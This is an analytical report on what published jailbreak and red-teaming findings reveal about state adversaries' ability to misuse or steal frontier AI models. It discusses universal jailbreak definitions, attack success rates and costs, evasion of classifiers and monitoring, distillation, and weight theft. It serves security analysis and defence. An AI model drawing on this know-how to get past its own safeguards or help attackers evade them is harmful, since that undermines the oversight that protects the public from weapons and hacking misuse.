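# Inferring state adversary capabilities from public AI red-teaming and jailbreak findings

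## Background: jailbreaks, state adversaries and threat models

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to get past the safeguards meant to prevent misuse. Researchers, paid testers, journalists and hobbyists look for jailbreaks and publish many of those they find. Foreign intelligence services have reason to look for them too, because a model that can find software flaws or plan laboratory work is useful for breaking into networks or building weapons, but these services don't publish their findings. Anyone who wants to know what such a service can do with a company's model therefore has to infer it from public findings.

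When someone outside an AI company publishes a jailbreak of its model, the company's engineers can usually fix the weakness. An analyst then has to judge what the finding implies about a state adversary, meaning a government service, or a group working for one, that wants to misuse or steal the model. If a hobbyist found the jailbreak in a weekend, a service with a large technical staff could presumably do the same, and may have done so months earlier. The finding therefore gives a lower bound on the adversary's capabilities, which may be greater, but it is hard to estimate by how much.

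### Safeguards and the jailbreaks that defeat them

Companies defend their strongest models in layers. Anthropic, an American company, lists four for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers (smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block the dangerous ones), controls who gets access to what, and searches past conversations for patterns of misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, but accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get a version that refuses a broader range of requests. Test results for the model are therefore harder to compare, because two people attacking it may face different defences.

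The importance of safeguards is easiest to see when a company offers the same model with and without them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of one model. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is available only to selected partners. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Somebody who jailbreaks Fable 5 is in effect trying to reach Mythos 5 without being a selected partner.

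Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets its own to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses this margin to sort jailbreaks by seriousness. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests within the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden tasks.

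A single bad answer is therefore weak evidence of a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a tester at the UK's AI Security Institute, contrasts a single toxic output with a "recipe" that repeatedly gets harmful and accurate information out of a model. Serious harm usually takes many steps, and an attacker who needs a new trick for each one is likely to get stuck or attract attention, while one with a recipe can complete them all. Anthropic built an early public contest around this difference, and VentureBeat reported that entrants had to get through eight levels of questions about chemical weapons with one jailbreak.

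Testers define "universal" jailbreaks differently. Under Anthropic's strict definition, a universal jailbreak lets the user deal with the model as if it had no safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the term for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests, and reports that the ones the institute found produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, counts any technique that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A jailbreak could meet FAR.AI's definition but not Anthropic's, so a headline about a "universal" jailbreak is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the finder used.

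Breadth also has to be weighed against capability gain, which is what a jailbreak gives attackers beyond the tools they already have. A technique that bypasses all of a weak model's safeguards may give a competent hacker nothing new. Under Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, scoring stops if the capability gain is zero, however broad the technique is.

### Who looks for jailbreaks, and what they publish

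Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. AI companies red-team their own models and pay outsiders to do it too. Many other people attack models without permission.

Researchers who write papers tend to be the most open. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests Fable 5 and another Claude model against four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The toolkit, HackAgent, is open source, so a foreign intelligence service can download it as easily as anyone else.

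Bounty hunters look for jailbreaks to win prize money and mostly do not publish what they find. Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of a system it had not yet released. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* lists another Anthropic offer, of up to $35,000, for which hunters must have relevant experience, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, object that such agreements never expire. Under Anthropic's terms, a hunter needs the company's consent to publish even a jailbreak it has already fixed, and OpenAI's terms are similar. Anthropic also runs a more open channel for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5, which pays nothing but requires no non-disclosure agreement. Finders may publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company.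 Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, attacked four leading models with one automated toolkit and published how much an attacker using it would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, a technique that worked in every domain tested would cost $58 to find. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000, though it deliberately held some attacks back.

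Government institutes see more than most outsiders because companies work with them on defences and often let them test models before release. In its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute said it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and it gave the hours of expert work that some of those jailbreaks took. The report does not name the models it compares by hours of work, and it omits details of the riskiest test tasks. According to Anthropic, when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing but had not found one.

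Journalists usually report the result but withhold the method. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) gives success rates for one simple prompt, from none in 20 attempts on GPT-5 to 243 in 250 on two OpenAI models that anyone can download. The reporters withheld the prompt because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem in several of the models. Scientists shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations with The New York Times for *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). One of the scientists, Stanford microbiologist David Relman, asked the paper not to name the pathogen in his conversation, and would not name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker.

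Hobbyists post jailbreak claims quickly, and outsiders often cannot check them. One hobbyist, known as Pliny the Liberator, published screenshots of Fable 5 discussing explosives and other sensitive subjects, along with the model's alleged internal instructions. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Screenshots rarely settle such disputes because they don't show how many attempts failed or whether the model's answers were correct.

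Davies remarks that hobbyists' posts on social media make models look easy to jailbreak, while company papers make them look hard to jailbreak. Both impressions can be accurate, because companies defend a few subjects, above all biological weapons, far more heavily than the rest, and the posts and papers may cover different subjects.

The confidentiality agreements matter more to the analyst because they keep some of the best findings by private citizens from ever becoming public. The published record therefore already understates what people outside government know, and any estimate of a state's secret knowledge has to start by accounting for that gap.

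### What a state has that the others lack

Money is a state's most obvious advantage and perhaps its least interesting. The prizes and search costs above are trivial sums for an intelligence service. Skilled staff with time matter more. FAR.AI's prices assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models real expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A state can also have its jailbreakers work with virologists or professional hackers. This makes the answers they extract more useful, because models often mix good advice with bad and an amateur cannot tell which is which. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who reviewed the Times transcripts, thought that some of them could help skilled biologists refine a plan of attack. However, experts gain less from asking when they already know the answers.

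Jailbreaks last longer when they are kept secret, because companies fix the weaknesses they hear about. A hobbyist who publishes a technique for credit therefore shortens its useful life. An intelligence service does not want credit and has no need to publish, but it cannot hide completely because it has to send its prompts to the company's servers. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find unreported jailbreaks.

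Governments also have legal power over the companies on their own soil. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 for all customers. Anthropic disputed the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Later that month, OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it would limit a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Anthropic has promised designated American agencies early access to its most capable models and the safeguards around them. Bounty hunters and foreign intelligence services get no comparable access.

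Some states have strong models of their own, or companies that make them. CBS News reports that China has embraced open-weight models and that researchers think this is narrowing the gap with the United States. Anyone can download, run and alter these models, including their safeguards. An intelligence service with a good domestic model needs to jailbreak a foreign one only for tasks the foreign model does better.

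The term "the state adversary" hides how much states differ. The United States can give orders to several of the leading AI companies. China cannot, but it has capable developers and can build on their work. Most governments have no leading AI company to command. A small, poor country's intelligence service may employ fewer skilled jailbreakers than FAR.AI does, so public findings may not be even a lower bound on what it can do. States also have different aims. One service may want to break into power grids and another to watch exiles, and the same jailbreak may suit only one of them.

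### Misuse and theft

A state can gain access to a model's abilities through misuse or theft. In misuse, the adversary opens accounts on the public service like any customer and tries to get past the safeguards. The model stays on the company's machines, where the company can watch conversations, close accounts and repair weaknesses. In theft, the adversary copies the model's files and runs them elsewhere, without the classifiers or monitoring, and the company can no longer repair weaknesses. The only remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse. The UK institute notes that basic techniques remove this training cheaply when the attacker holds the model's files.

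Misuse and theft call for different defences. For Astra, OpenAI added encryption of the model's saved files and stricter isolation, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Those measures protect the files but don't stop a customer from misusing the model with a clever prompt. Classifiers, in turn, don't stop an intruder who has copied the files. Public jailbreak findings provide evidence about misuse but very little about theft.

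In distillation, an adversary sends a model many questions through its public service and trains another model on the answers. This copies some of the original model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to build competing models this way in authoritarian countries, and Fable 5 has classifiers to detect distillation.

### Zero-days, rediscovery and threat models

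Much of the evidence and vocabulary for discussing secret knowledge comes from ordinary software security. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Governments and criminals prize zero-days because no fix exists. An unpublished jailbreak is similar in that it works until the AI company finds out, but Anthropic observes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

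Rediscovery, or collision, happens when a second party independently finds a flaw that someone already holds. Lead time is the interval between a secret discovery and the same discovery in public. Both affect how much can be inferred about a private stockpile from public findings. If outsiders soon rediscover most of what an intelligence service has found, the service is never far ahead of the published findings, but if they seldom do, it may hold many flaws that nobody else has found.

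A threat model is a written account of who may attack, with what means, and what the defences must withstand. OpenAI's statement on Astra contains a short one, which covers two dangers, malicious people using the model and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. It requires the safeguards to stop malicious users from developing attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems. The statement does not specify how much money, staff or time those users might have.

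Assumptions about who the attacker is can change a product. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, it began diverting most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It said it did this because it was concerned about well-resourced malicious actors and because models had become better at real scientific work. The change mainly hurts ordinary biologists, who get the weaker model's answers to harmless questions.

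## What a published jailbreak shows about what a state can do

An analyst who reads about a new jailbreak and concludes that a foreign intelligence service could do the same is relying on four premises:

1. The finding is real: the technique gets harmful help out of the model.
2. The state knows the technique or could find it.
3. The state can use the technique on the model it cares about.
4. The technique still works.

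If all four hold for the same state at the same time, that state can do at least what the finder did. But a jailbreak that got answers about chemical weapons out of one model in July supports a claim only about chemistry, that model and July. The same state might get nothing on biology, or nothing from a rival company's model.

### Testing the premises

Suppose a hobbyist posts a chatbot's recipe for a nerve agent, and a chemist sees that the reaction would produce nothing dangerous. The safeguards did fail, but a state that repeated the jailbreak would gain a worthless recipe. Careful tests can also leave it unclear whether a jailbreak produces useful answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of FAR.AI's tests, in which automated judges scored the models' answers and staff checked 600 of them by hand. The judges counted 2.3% of failed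 attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so FAR.AI's totals are probably too low. However, nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The paper cites recent research suggesting that jailbreaks degrade a model's answers less as models become more capable, which makes worthless recipes less of a worry with the leading models.

If the finder of a jailbreak publishes the whole method, it is safe to assume the state knows it, because the state's staff can read it like anyone else. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes state-backed hackers copying public jailbreak prompts into Gemini, Google's AI model.

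If the finder withholds the method, the analyst has to judge whether the state could find it on its own, and the finder may have had advantages that the state lacks. A contractor might find a jailbreak in two days because the company showed her how its classifiers score each request. A foreign intelligence service with ordinary accounts might need months to find the same jailbreak, or might never find it.

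Luck can also make a jailbreak look easier to find than it was. If 10,000 hobbyists each spend a weekend attacking a model and one of them succeeds, the discovery took 20,000 days of work, or about 90 working years, even though the headline will be that an amateur broke the model in a weekend. A government team of 20 people no better than the hobbyists would need more than four years to put in the same effort.

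Success rates over many attempts are a better guide than a single published jailbreak because they include the failures. Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks against Grok 4.5, and 63 were universal jailbreaks in at least one subject, compared with 385 of the 500 attacks that one experienced red-teamer assembled. A state that wants to jailbreak this model therefore needs little more than one such person, whom most intelligence services could presumably hire.

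A state may understand a published jailbreak and still be unable to use it. For example, a university team might break an open-weight model with an attack that needs the model's files. A state couldn't run that attack on a closed model, because the files are on the company's machines.

A state could get around this obstacle in two ways. It may be able to build the attack on one model and use it on another. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski et al., 2025) found that some attacks developed on one model also worked on a separately released model with stronger defences. The paper studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, but a jailbreak might carry over in the same way. The state may also steal the files. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers,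 FT Reports*, which relays a Financial Times story of December 2026, security reviews placed both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale.

A company may instead refuse customers from the state's territory. This keeps out the state's ordinary citizens, but intelligence officers can open accounts abroad or under false names. Google identified state-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries among Gemini's users, and Iranian and Chinese groups were the most active.

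The choice of model matters more. Timm and colleagues found that some techniques raised the success rate in every subject on both models they broke, while others helped only in some cases. A jailbreak of Grok is therefore weak evidence that anyone can jailbreak Fable 5, which resisted every attack in the same tests.

Finally, the technique may have stopped working because the company fixed the weakness before a service read about the jailbreak. This seems to be common with prompts that circulate widely. The public prompts that state-backed hackers copied into Gemini all failed. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies to do badly because companies patch them, so they built a new version of each public attack from its general idea. A fix that blocks one prompt can leave the underlying weakness open, and a capable service would look for that weakness.

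An analyst can't assume that jailbreak findings for one model apply to its successor, because they may hold in some subjects and not in others. Expert-designed attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for the newer Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, including explosives, they produced at least about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3.

A finding can still be useful when a premise fails. For example, a jailbreak that the company has since fixed still shows that an attacker with the finder's skills could have misused the model before the fix. It also shows that the company's testing missed the weakness, which is a reason to expect other weaknesses.

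### Knowing, being able and doing

What a state knows, what it can do and what it is doing are different things, though accounts of state hacking often blur them. An intelligence service may know of an attack that it can't use because it lacks the model's files. Another may not know how to jailbreak a model because it has never tried, but be able to work it out within a week. A third may have a working jailbreak and not use it, because its own country's model is good enough or because it is saving the jailbreak for something more important.

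Once a jailbreak is published with its full method, any state that is paying attention knows at least that method. A publication that withholds the method shows only that a jailbreak exists. Neither kind of publication sets a lower bound on what a state can do unless the other premises also hold, and neither sets any bound on what the state is doing. The state may ignore the jailbreak, or it may already have been using it for a year.

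Publishing a jailbreak can spread knowledge of the method while reducing the ability to use it. Every intelligence service learns the method, but so does the company, which can then fix the weakness. A service that had been using the same technique in secret loses it once the fix is in place. The analyst therefore has to date any claim about ability, and the evidence may support only a claim such as "the state could do this until the fix in August."

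Evidence about what states are doing comes mainly from AI companies, which can see some of it in their own records. Google reported in 2025 that it had seen no original or persistent attempts by state-backed groups to attack Gemini through prompts. One group asked for code to flood websites with traffic, got a refusal and abandoned the session. In February 2026, Google reported that state-backed hackers had made AI models an essential tool for research and for writing deceptive emails, but it had still not observed them attacking the leading models directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of distillation, none of these operations used Fable or Mythos models.

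This evidence doesn't settle whether states can jailbreak the strongest models. Hackers who get what they need from a weaker model have little reason to attack a stronger one, and an intelligence service that succeeds without being noticed won't appear in any company's report. The activity that companies detect is therefore a lower bound on what states are doing, and it doesn't show the limit of what they can do.

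Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gives an everyday example of the same gap in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). He writes that he has used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online shop for 15 years without incident. Many people could presumably have guessed it with a computer, but apparently nobody did.

### Whether states know more than the public

The argument so far doesn't assume that a state has secret knowledge. A published jailbreak sets a lower bound on what a state can do, and that bound holds whether the state only reads the papers or is years ahead of them. The common assumption that intelligence services are well ahead of published research therefore needs separate evidence.

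Part of the claim is almost trivially true, because an intelligence service that reads everything published and makes one discovery of its own knows more than the published record contains. The dispute is about how much more it knows, and whether that extra knowledge would let it do anything serious.

One argument for a large gap is that a government can pay skilled people to attack models full time for years. The UK AI Security Institute has such a team, which spends much of its time looking for new attacks. Davies compares its results on two models released six months apart. The team needed about ten minutes to jailbreak the earlier model, using a public attack it already knew, and more than seven hours to jailbreak the later one. Davies expects determined attackers to become more sophisticated as defences do. A hostile service could employ similar people, but it would not have the institute's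 working relationship with the companies, so the institute's times are only a rough guide to how long the service would need.

The two times also suggest that secret knowledge would matter most against well-defended models, especially on heavily guarded subjects such as biology, because original work makes more of a difference there. The team needed only what was already public to break the weaker model, so a secret stock of jailbreaks would have added little.

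An intelligence service could also be behind the public in research and still have more usable attacks, because an unpublished jailbreak should last longer. Suppose that the public finds ten jailbreaks a month and companies fix each of them within a month, while the service finds two a month and each keeps working for a year. At any given time, the public has about ten working jailbreaks and the service has about 24. These numbers are invented, and a year may be too long, because fixing a published jailbreak may also block secret ones that depend on the same weakness, and a new model may block more.

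The public record, however, pools the work of thousands of people. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions to attack 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and the contestants broke the defences in every scenario they tried. Few intelligence services could assemble such a varied group of attackers.

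Most AI talent also appears to work outside government. None of the institutions behind that paper is a government body, though a single author list is weak evidence. A service can hire contractors, and some states can order companies to help. Even so, a service that recruits in secret from one country has a much smaller pool to choose from than the public does.

A state intelligence service can use published findings for free, so the public record can't get ahead of a service that reads it, however many people contribute. More contributors can still shrink the service's lead, because they make it more likely that someone will rediscover what it has kept secret. How often this happens has to be measured, and the best evidence on how long secret knowledge stays ahead comes from codebreaking and software flaws rather than from AI.

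A service with a skilled full-time team probably has some jailbreaks that the public lacks. The arguments do not establish how many it has or how many months ahead of the public it is, and they give no reason to expect the same of a state without such a team.

### Why a failed search sets no upper bound

One working jailbreak proves that a model's safeguards can fail, but failed attempts, however many, can't rule that out, because the successful attack may not have happened yet. Herley makes this point about computer security in general, arguing that no observation could show that a system is secure.

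FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but its search left out many attacks that a state could try. Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 attacks, but the techniques they had collected could be combined in more than 100 million ways. They also excluded attacks that adapt to the target model as they go, because running these at the scale of the study would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. A state that wants to break one model for one purpose does not have to attack several models on hundreds of questions, so it can spend its whole budget on the methods that FAR.AI left out.

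A failed search for attacks can greatly understate how vulnerable a defence is, as Nasr and colleagues showed when they attacked 12 defences. Two of the defences let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to the defences, more than 95% got through those same two, which had not changed.

An absence of published jailbreaks is weaker evidence than a failed test, because non-disclosure agreements keep some successes private.

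Failed searches still provide some evidence. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out how much a clean test result should change someone's mind, which depends on how likely the test was to succeed against an unsafe model compared with a safe one. If a few hundred questions produce no harmful answers, that can be strong evidence that a common failure is absent. It is almost no evidence that a very rare failure is absent, and very little evidence about whether a different method would work.

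FAR.AI's result is therefore decent evidence that an amateur with the same tools would struggle to jailbreak Fable 5. It is much weaker evidence about an intelligence service with better tools, because FAR.AI would probably have failed whether or not such a service could succeed. A long, unsuccessful search by people with methods close to the state's own would be stronger evidence, but it would only make a state's success less likely, not rule it out.

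### Assuming that the enemy knows the system

Cipher designers have long had to plan for opponents without knowing what those opponents know. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers. One of them, as stated in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay secret, and the users can easily change it.

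The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put the rule as "the enemy knows the system". *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* defends this assumption as "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since even the designer of an entirely new cipher has to expect the enemy to work it out eventually. The paper's own contents were at first kept from the public, in a confidential report in 1946.

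For an AI company, Kerckhoffs's rule means designing safeguards that still work when the attacker knows how they were built. Nasr and colleagues cite it when they argue for testing defences against attackers who know the design and have plenty of computing power. Yang and colleagues went further and gave the attacker copies of the model saved partway through its training, which no outsider would normally have. These copies raised the success rate of attacks on leading defences against prompt injection from near zero to as high as 96%. Other researchers later broke the same defences without the copies, which showed that the unrealistic test had found a real weakness early.

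The comparison with ciphers is limited. A cipher can stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. An AI model's safeguards have no obvious small secret that would keep the model safe from someone who knew the rest. A company that follows the rule strictly may find that none of its safeguards pass, and it then has to plan for what happens after they fail, for example by monitoring accounts and closing them.

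The rule does not require the company to publish everything, either. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which applies Kerckhoffs's principle to AI, calls it risky to rely on secrecy as the main protection but accepts it as one measure among many. Keeping the details of a classifier private may slow an attacker down, but it would be a mistake to count on that.

The rule also doesn't imply that the enemy can do everything. Shannon's enemy knows the whole system but still can't immediately read a message without the key. Likewise, a company can assume that a state knows how the company's classifiers work without assuming that the state can beat them. If the company also assumes that the state can beat them, it should say so and give a separate reason.

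When designing its monitoring, a company can assume that a state holds a universal jailbreak for its best model, even if its own analysts put the chance at one in five. Engineers likewise design a bridge to survive a once-in-a-century flood without predicting one next year. The assumption is meant to make the design robust, so it doesn't have to match the analysts' estimate of what is true.

An official who mistakes the company's threat model for intelligence may report that the state has a universal jailbreak when nobody has seen any sign of one. An engineer who makes the opposite mistake, treating an intelligence estimate as a threat model, may drop a safeguard because analysts think it probably won't be needed. Shannon's phrase makes this confusion easier because it combines a reason for designing in a certain way ("safe") with a prediction ("in the long run realistic"). The prediction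 has no date, so it can't support a claim about what a state can do this year.

Herley's argument explains why the confusion tends to last. A successful attack will disprove a company's assumption that attackers can't do something, but nothing the company observes will disprove the assumption that they can, since an attacker who hasn't struck may only be waiting. The company can therefore find reasons to add defences but never to remove them, and Herley warns that defenders end up with many wasteful measures and no good way to rank them. An analyst can avoid this problem and revise an estimate down as well as up, but only after saying what evidence would lower it.

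## How to grade a published finding

Before inferring a state's capabilities from a published jailbreak, an analyst has to work out what the finder achieved. That means asking which model and version the finder attacked, with what access, how many attempts it took, who judged the outputs, whether the outputs were correct and dangerous, and whether weaker tools would have given the same help. Few published findings come with answers to all six questions, and each missing answer weakens the claim that the finding can support.

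### The model, its version and the finder's access

A product's name is not enough to identify a model. In 2025, NBC News tested several OpenAI models with one prompt meant to get instructions for making weapons. GPT-5 refused every time. The prompt worked 93% of the time on the older o4-mini and 49% of the time on GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT switched users to after they used up their message quota. The result in ChatGPT therefore depended partly on how many messages the user had already sent.

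Flagged requests to Fable 5 go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to SecurityWeek. A dangerous answer in a Fable 5 conversation may therefore come from Opus 4.8, in which case the finder has not accessed Fable 5's abilities.

Newer versions of a model are not always harder to jailbreak. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 and with its successor, Fable 5.1. On the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, 2.7% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5, 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1. The tests of Fable 5.1 came months later and used a different attacking model, which may account for part of the difference.

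The attackers in that study could only send text and read the reply, as any customer can. Timm and colleagues worked in the same way for FAR.AI's leaderboard. Such findings carry over to a state fairly easily, because a state can open accounts too. They also show which layer of the defences stopped the requests, which matters because a thief who copied the model's files would not face the outer filters. When Timm and colleagues sent their harmful requests without any jailbreak, Fable 5's outer filters blocked every one before the model replied. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked most requests about biology and hacking but almost none about chemistry, so its resistance in chemistry came mostly from other layers, such as refusal training.

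### How many attempts it took

A short run of failures is weak evidence that a prompt doesn't work. NBC reported no successes in 20 attempts against GPT-5, but the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate 20 failures in a row would happen about one time in 20.

Low success rates offer limited protection against someone who can keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a model's safeguards break in a single attempt. In November 2026, that chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon. In practice, some requests fail however often an attacker repeats them, so an attacker who needs one particular answer may need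 far more attempts, and the company may close the account first.

The word "attempt" also covers very different amounts of effort. In the study of the three Claude models, Fable 5 gave 620 harmful answers in 66,374 attempts, a success rate of 0.9%. But 46,956 of those attempts used fixed templates, and only 17 of the template attempts worked. The most successful kind of attack, which adapts to the model's replies, worked in 393 of 7,826 attempts, or 5%, and each attempt could involve many messages. An attacker would choose the method that works best, so 5% is the more useful figure.

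Knowing how a model responds without a jailbreak also helps. Timm and colleagues sent each plain request ten times. Of the 180 most technical requests, Grok 4.5 answered 15 at least once, while Fable 5 answered none. Seven of those 15 were about radiological and nuclear weapons.

For human attackers, hours are usually a better measure of effort than attempts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two contests to break a system of classifiers that screen both requests and answers. In the first, a paid bounty programme with a top prize of $15,000, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. Nobody found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Because the prototype refused too many harmless requests, Anthropic built a more permissive version and opened it to the public for a week in February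 2025. In that contest, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours, and four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

The difference between the two results could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the second version was weaker. If a universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours on average for both versions, a 3,000-hour contest would still end without one about 44% of the time. Together, the two contests suggest that a universal jailbreak of that system took several thousand hours of work by people of mixed ability. A team of 20 working full time could put in that many hours in about two months, which is well within a state's means.

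Anthropic reports a similar effort before it released Fable 5. Government testers, outside organisations and its own staff attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. The total doesn't show how much of that time came from experts who knew the defences, whose hours are worth more than a newcomer's.

### Who judged the answers, and whether they were any good

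Most large studies use AI models as judges, and the choice of judge can change the result severalfold. The study of the three Claude models used five models from different companies to re-examine 6,840 apparent successes, and counted an answer only if at least four of the five classified it as harmful. GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% of the answers as harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20%, so a researcher who used only the first could have reported three times as many jailbreaks as one who used only the second.

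The panel also rejected many successes that a single model had flagged during the attacks. For Fable 5, it rejected about 40% in one kind of adaptive attack and about 70% in another. A finding that rests on one automated judge therefore deserves less weight, though how much less is hard for outsiders to estimate.

Judges who agree that an answer is harmful may still be wrong about whether it would work. Nobody checked correctness in FAR.AI's tests. The staff who labelled answers by hand passed a technical answer if it was specific enough for an expert to check. A state's chemists could at least spot an error in such an answer and ask again.

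For *We set out to craft the perfect phishing scam* (2025), Reuters reporters got popular chatbots to write fraudulent emails and sent nine of them to 108 elderly volunteers, about 11% of whom clicked on a link. This is better evidence that the output works than any judge's score. However, all nine emails came from chatbots, so the test does not show whether a human fraudster would have done worse. A state that already employs fluent writers may gain little from chatbots except speed.

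### What weaker tools already provide

A jailbreak that is real, cheap and repeatable may still give a state no new capability. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor also worked on it unchanged. A state could download the model and strip out its safeguards anyway, so the finding hardly changes an estimate of what the state can do. The finding is more useful as a baseline, because a jailbreak of any other model matters to a state only if it provides something DeepSeek-V4-Pro does not.

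FAR.AI's leaderboard can't show whether the jailbreaks it counts meet that condition. Timm and colleagues had a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro answer their harmful requests, then used its answers to list the harmful details to look for in responses to each request. An answer from Grok 4.5 or any other model passed this part of the test if it contained at least half of those details. A state with DeepSeek-V4-Pro could therefore already get roughly the kind of answer that counted as a success, and the test was not designed to measure how much better Grok's answers were.

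Claims on social media tend to leave nearly all of the questions unanswered. Pliny the Liberator's screenshots of Fable 5, for example, do not show which model wrote the answers or whether weaker tools would have given the same ones. Anthropic disputed the claim, but it has an interest in the matter. Such a post is a reason to test the technique independently, but it should not change an estimate by itself.

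### What FAR.AI's prices mean

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures the strength of a model's safeguards in dollars, which makes the results easy to quote and misread. For the tests, in June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert ones.

The team also prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half were narrow technical questions, which outside experts reviewed, and half were openly malicious. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests in a subject. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on a set of 24, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on all 72. An attack that succeeded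 on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Published cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

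Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded no universal jailbreaks.

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing what the team spent on random attacks against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, the team spent about $3,700 and found 63. In the full results, a jailbreak counted if it worked in any one subject, and none of the 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. These results do not support the description of $58 in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, as the price of an attack that worked in every subject.

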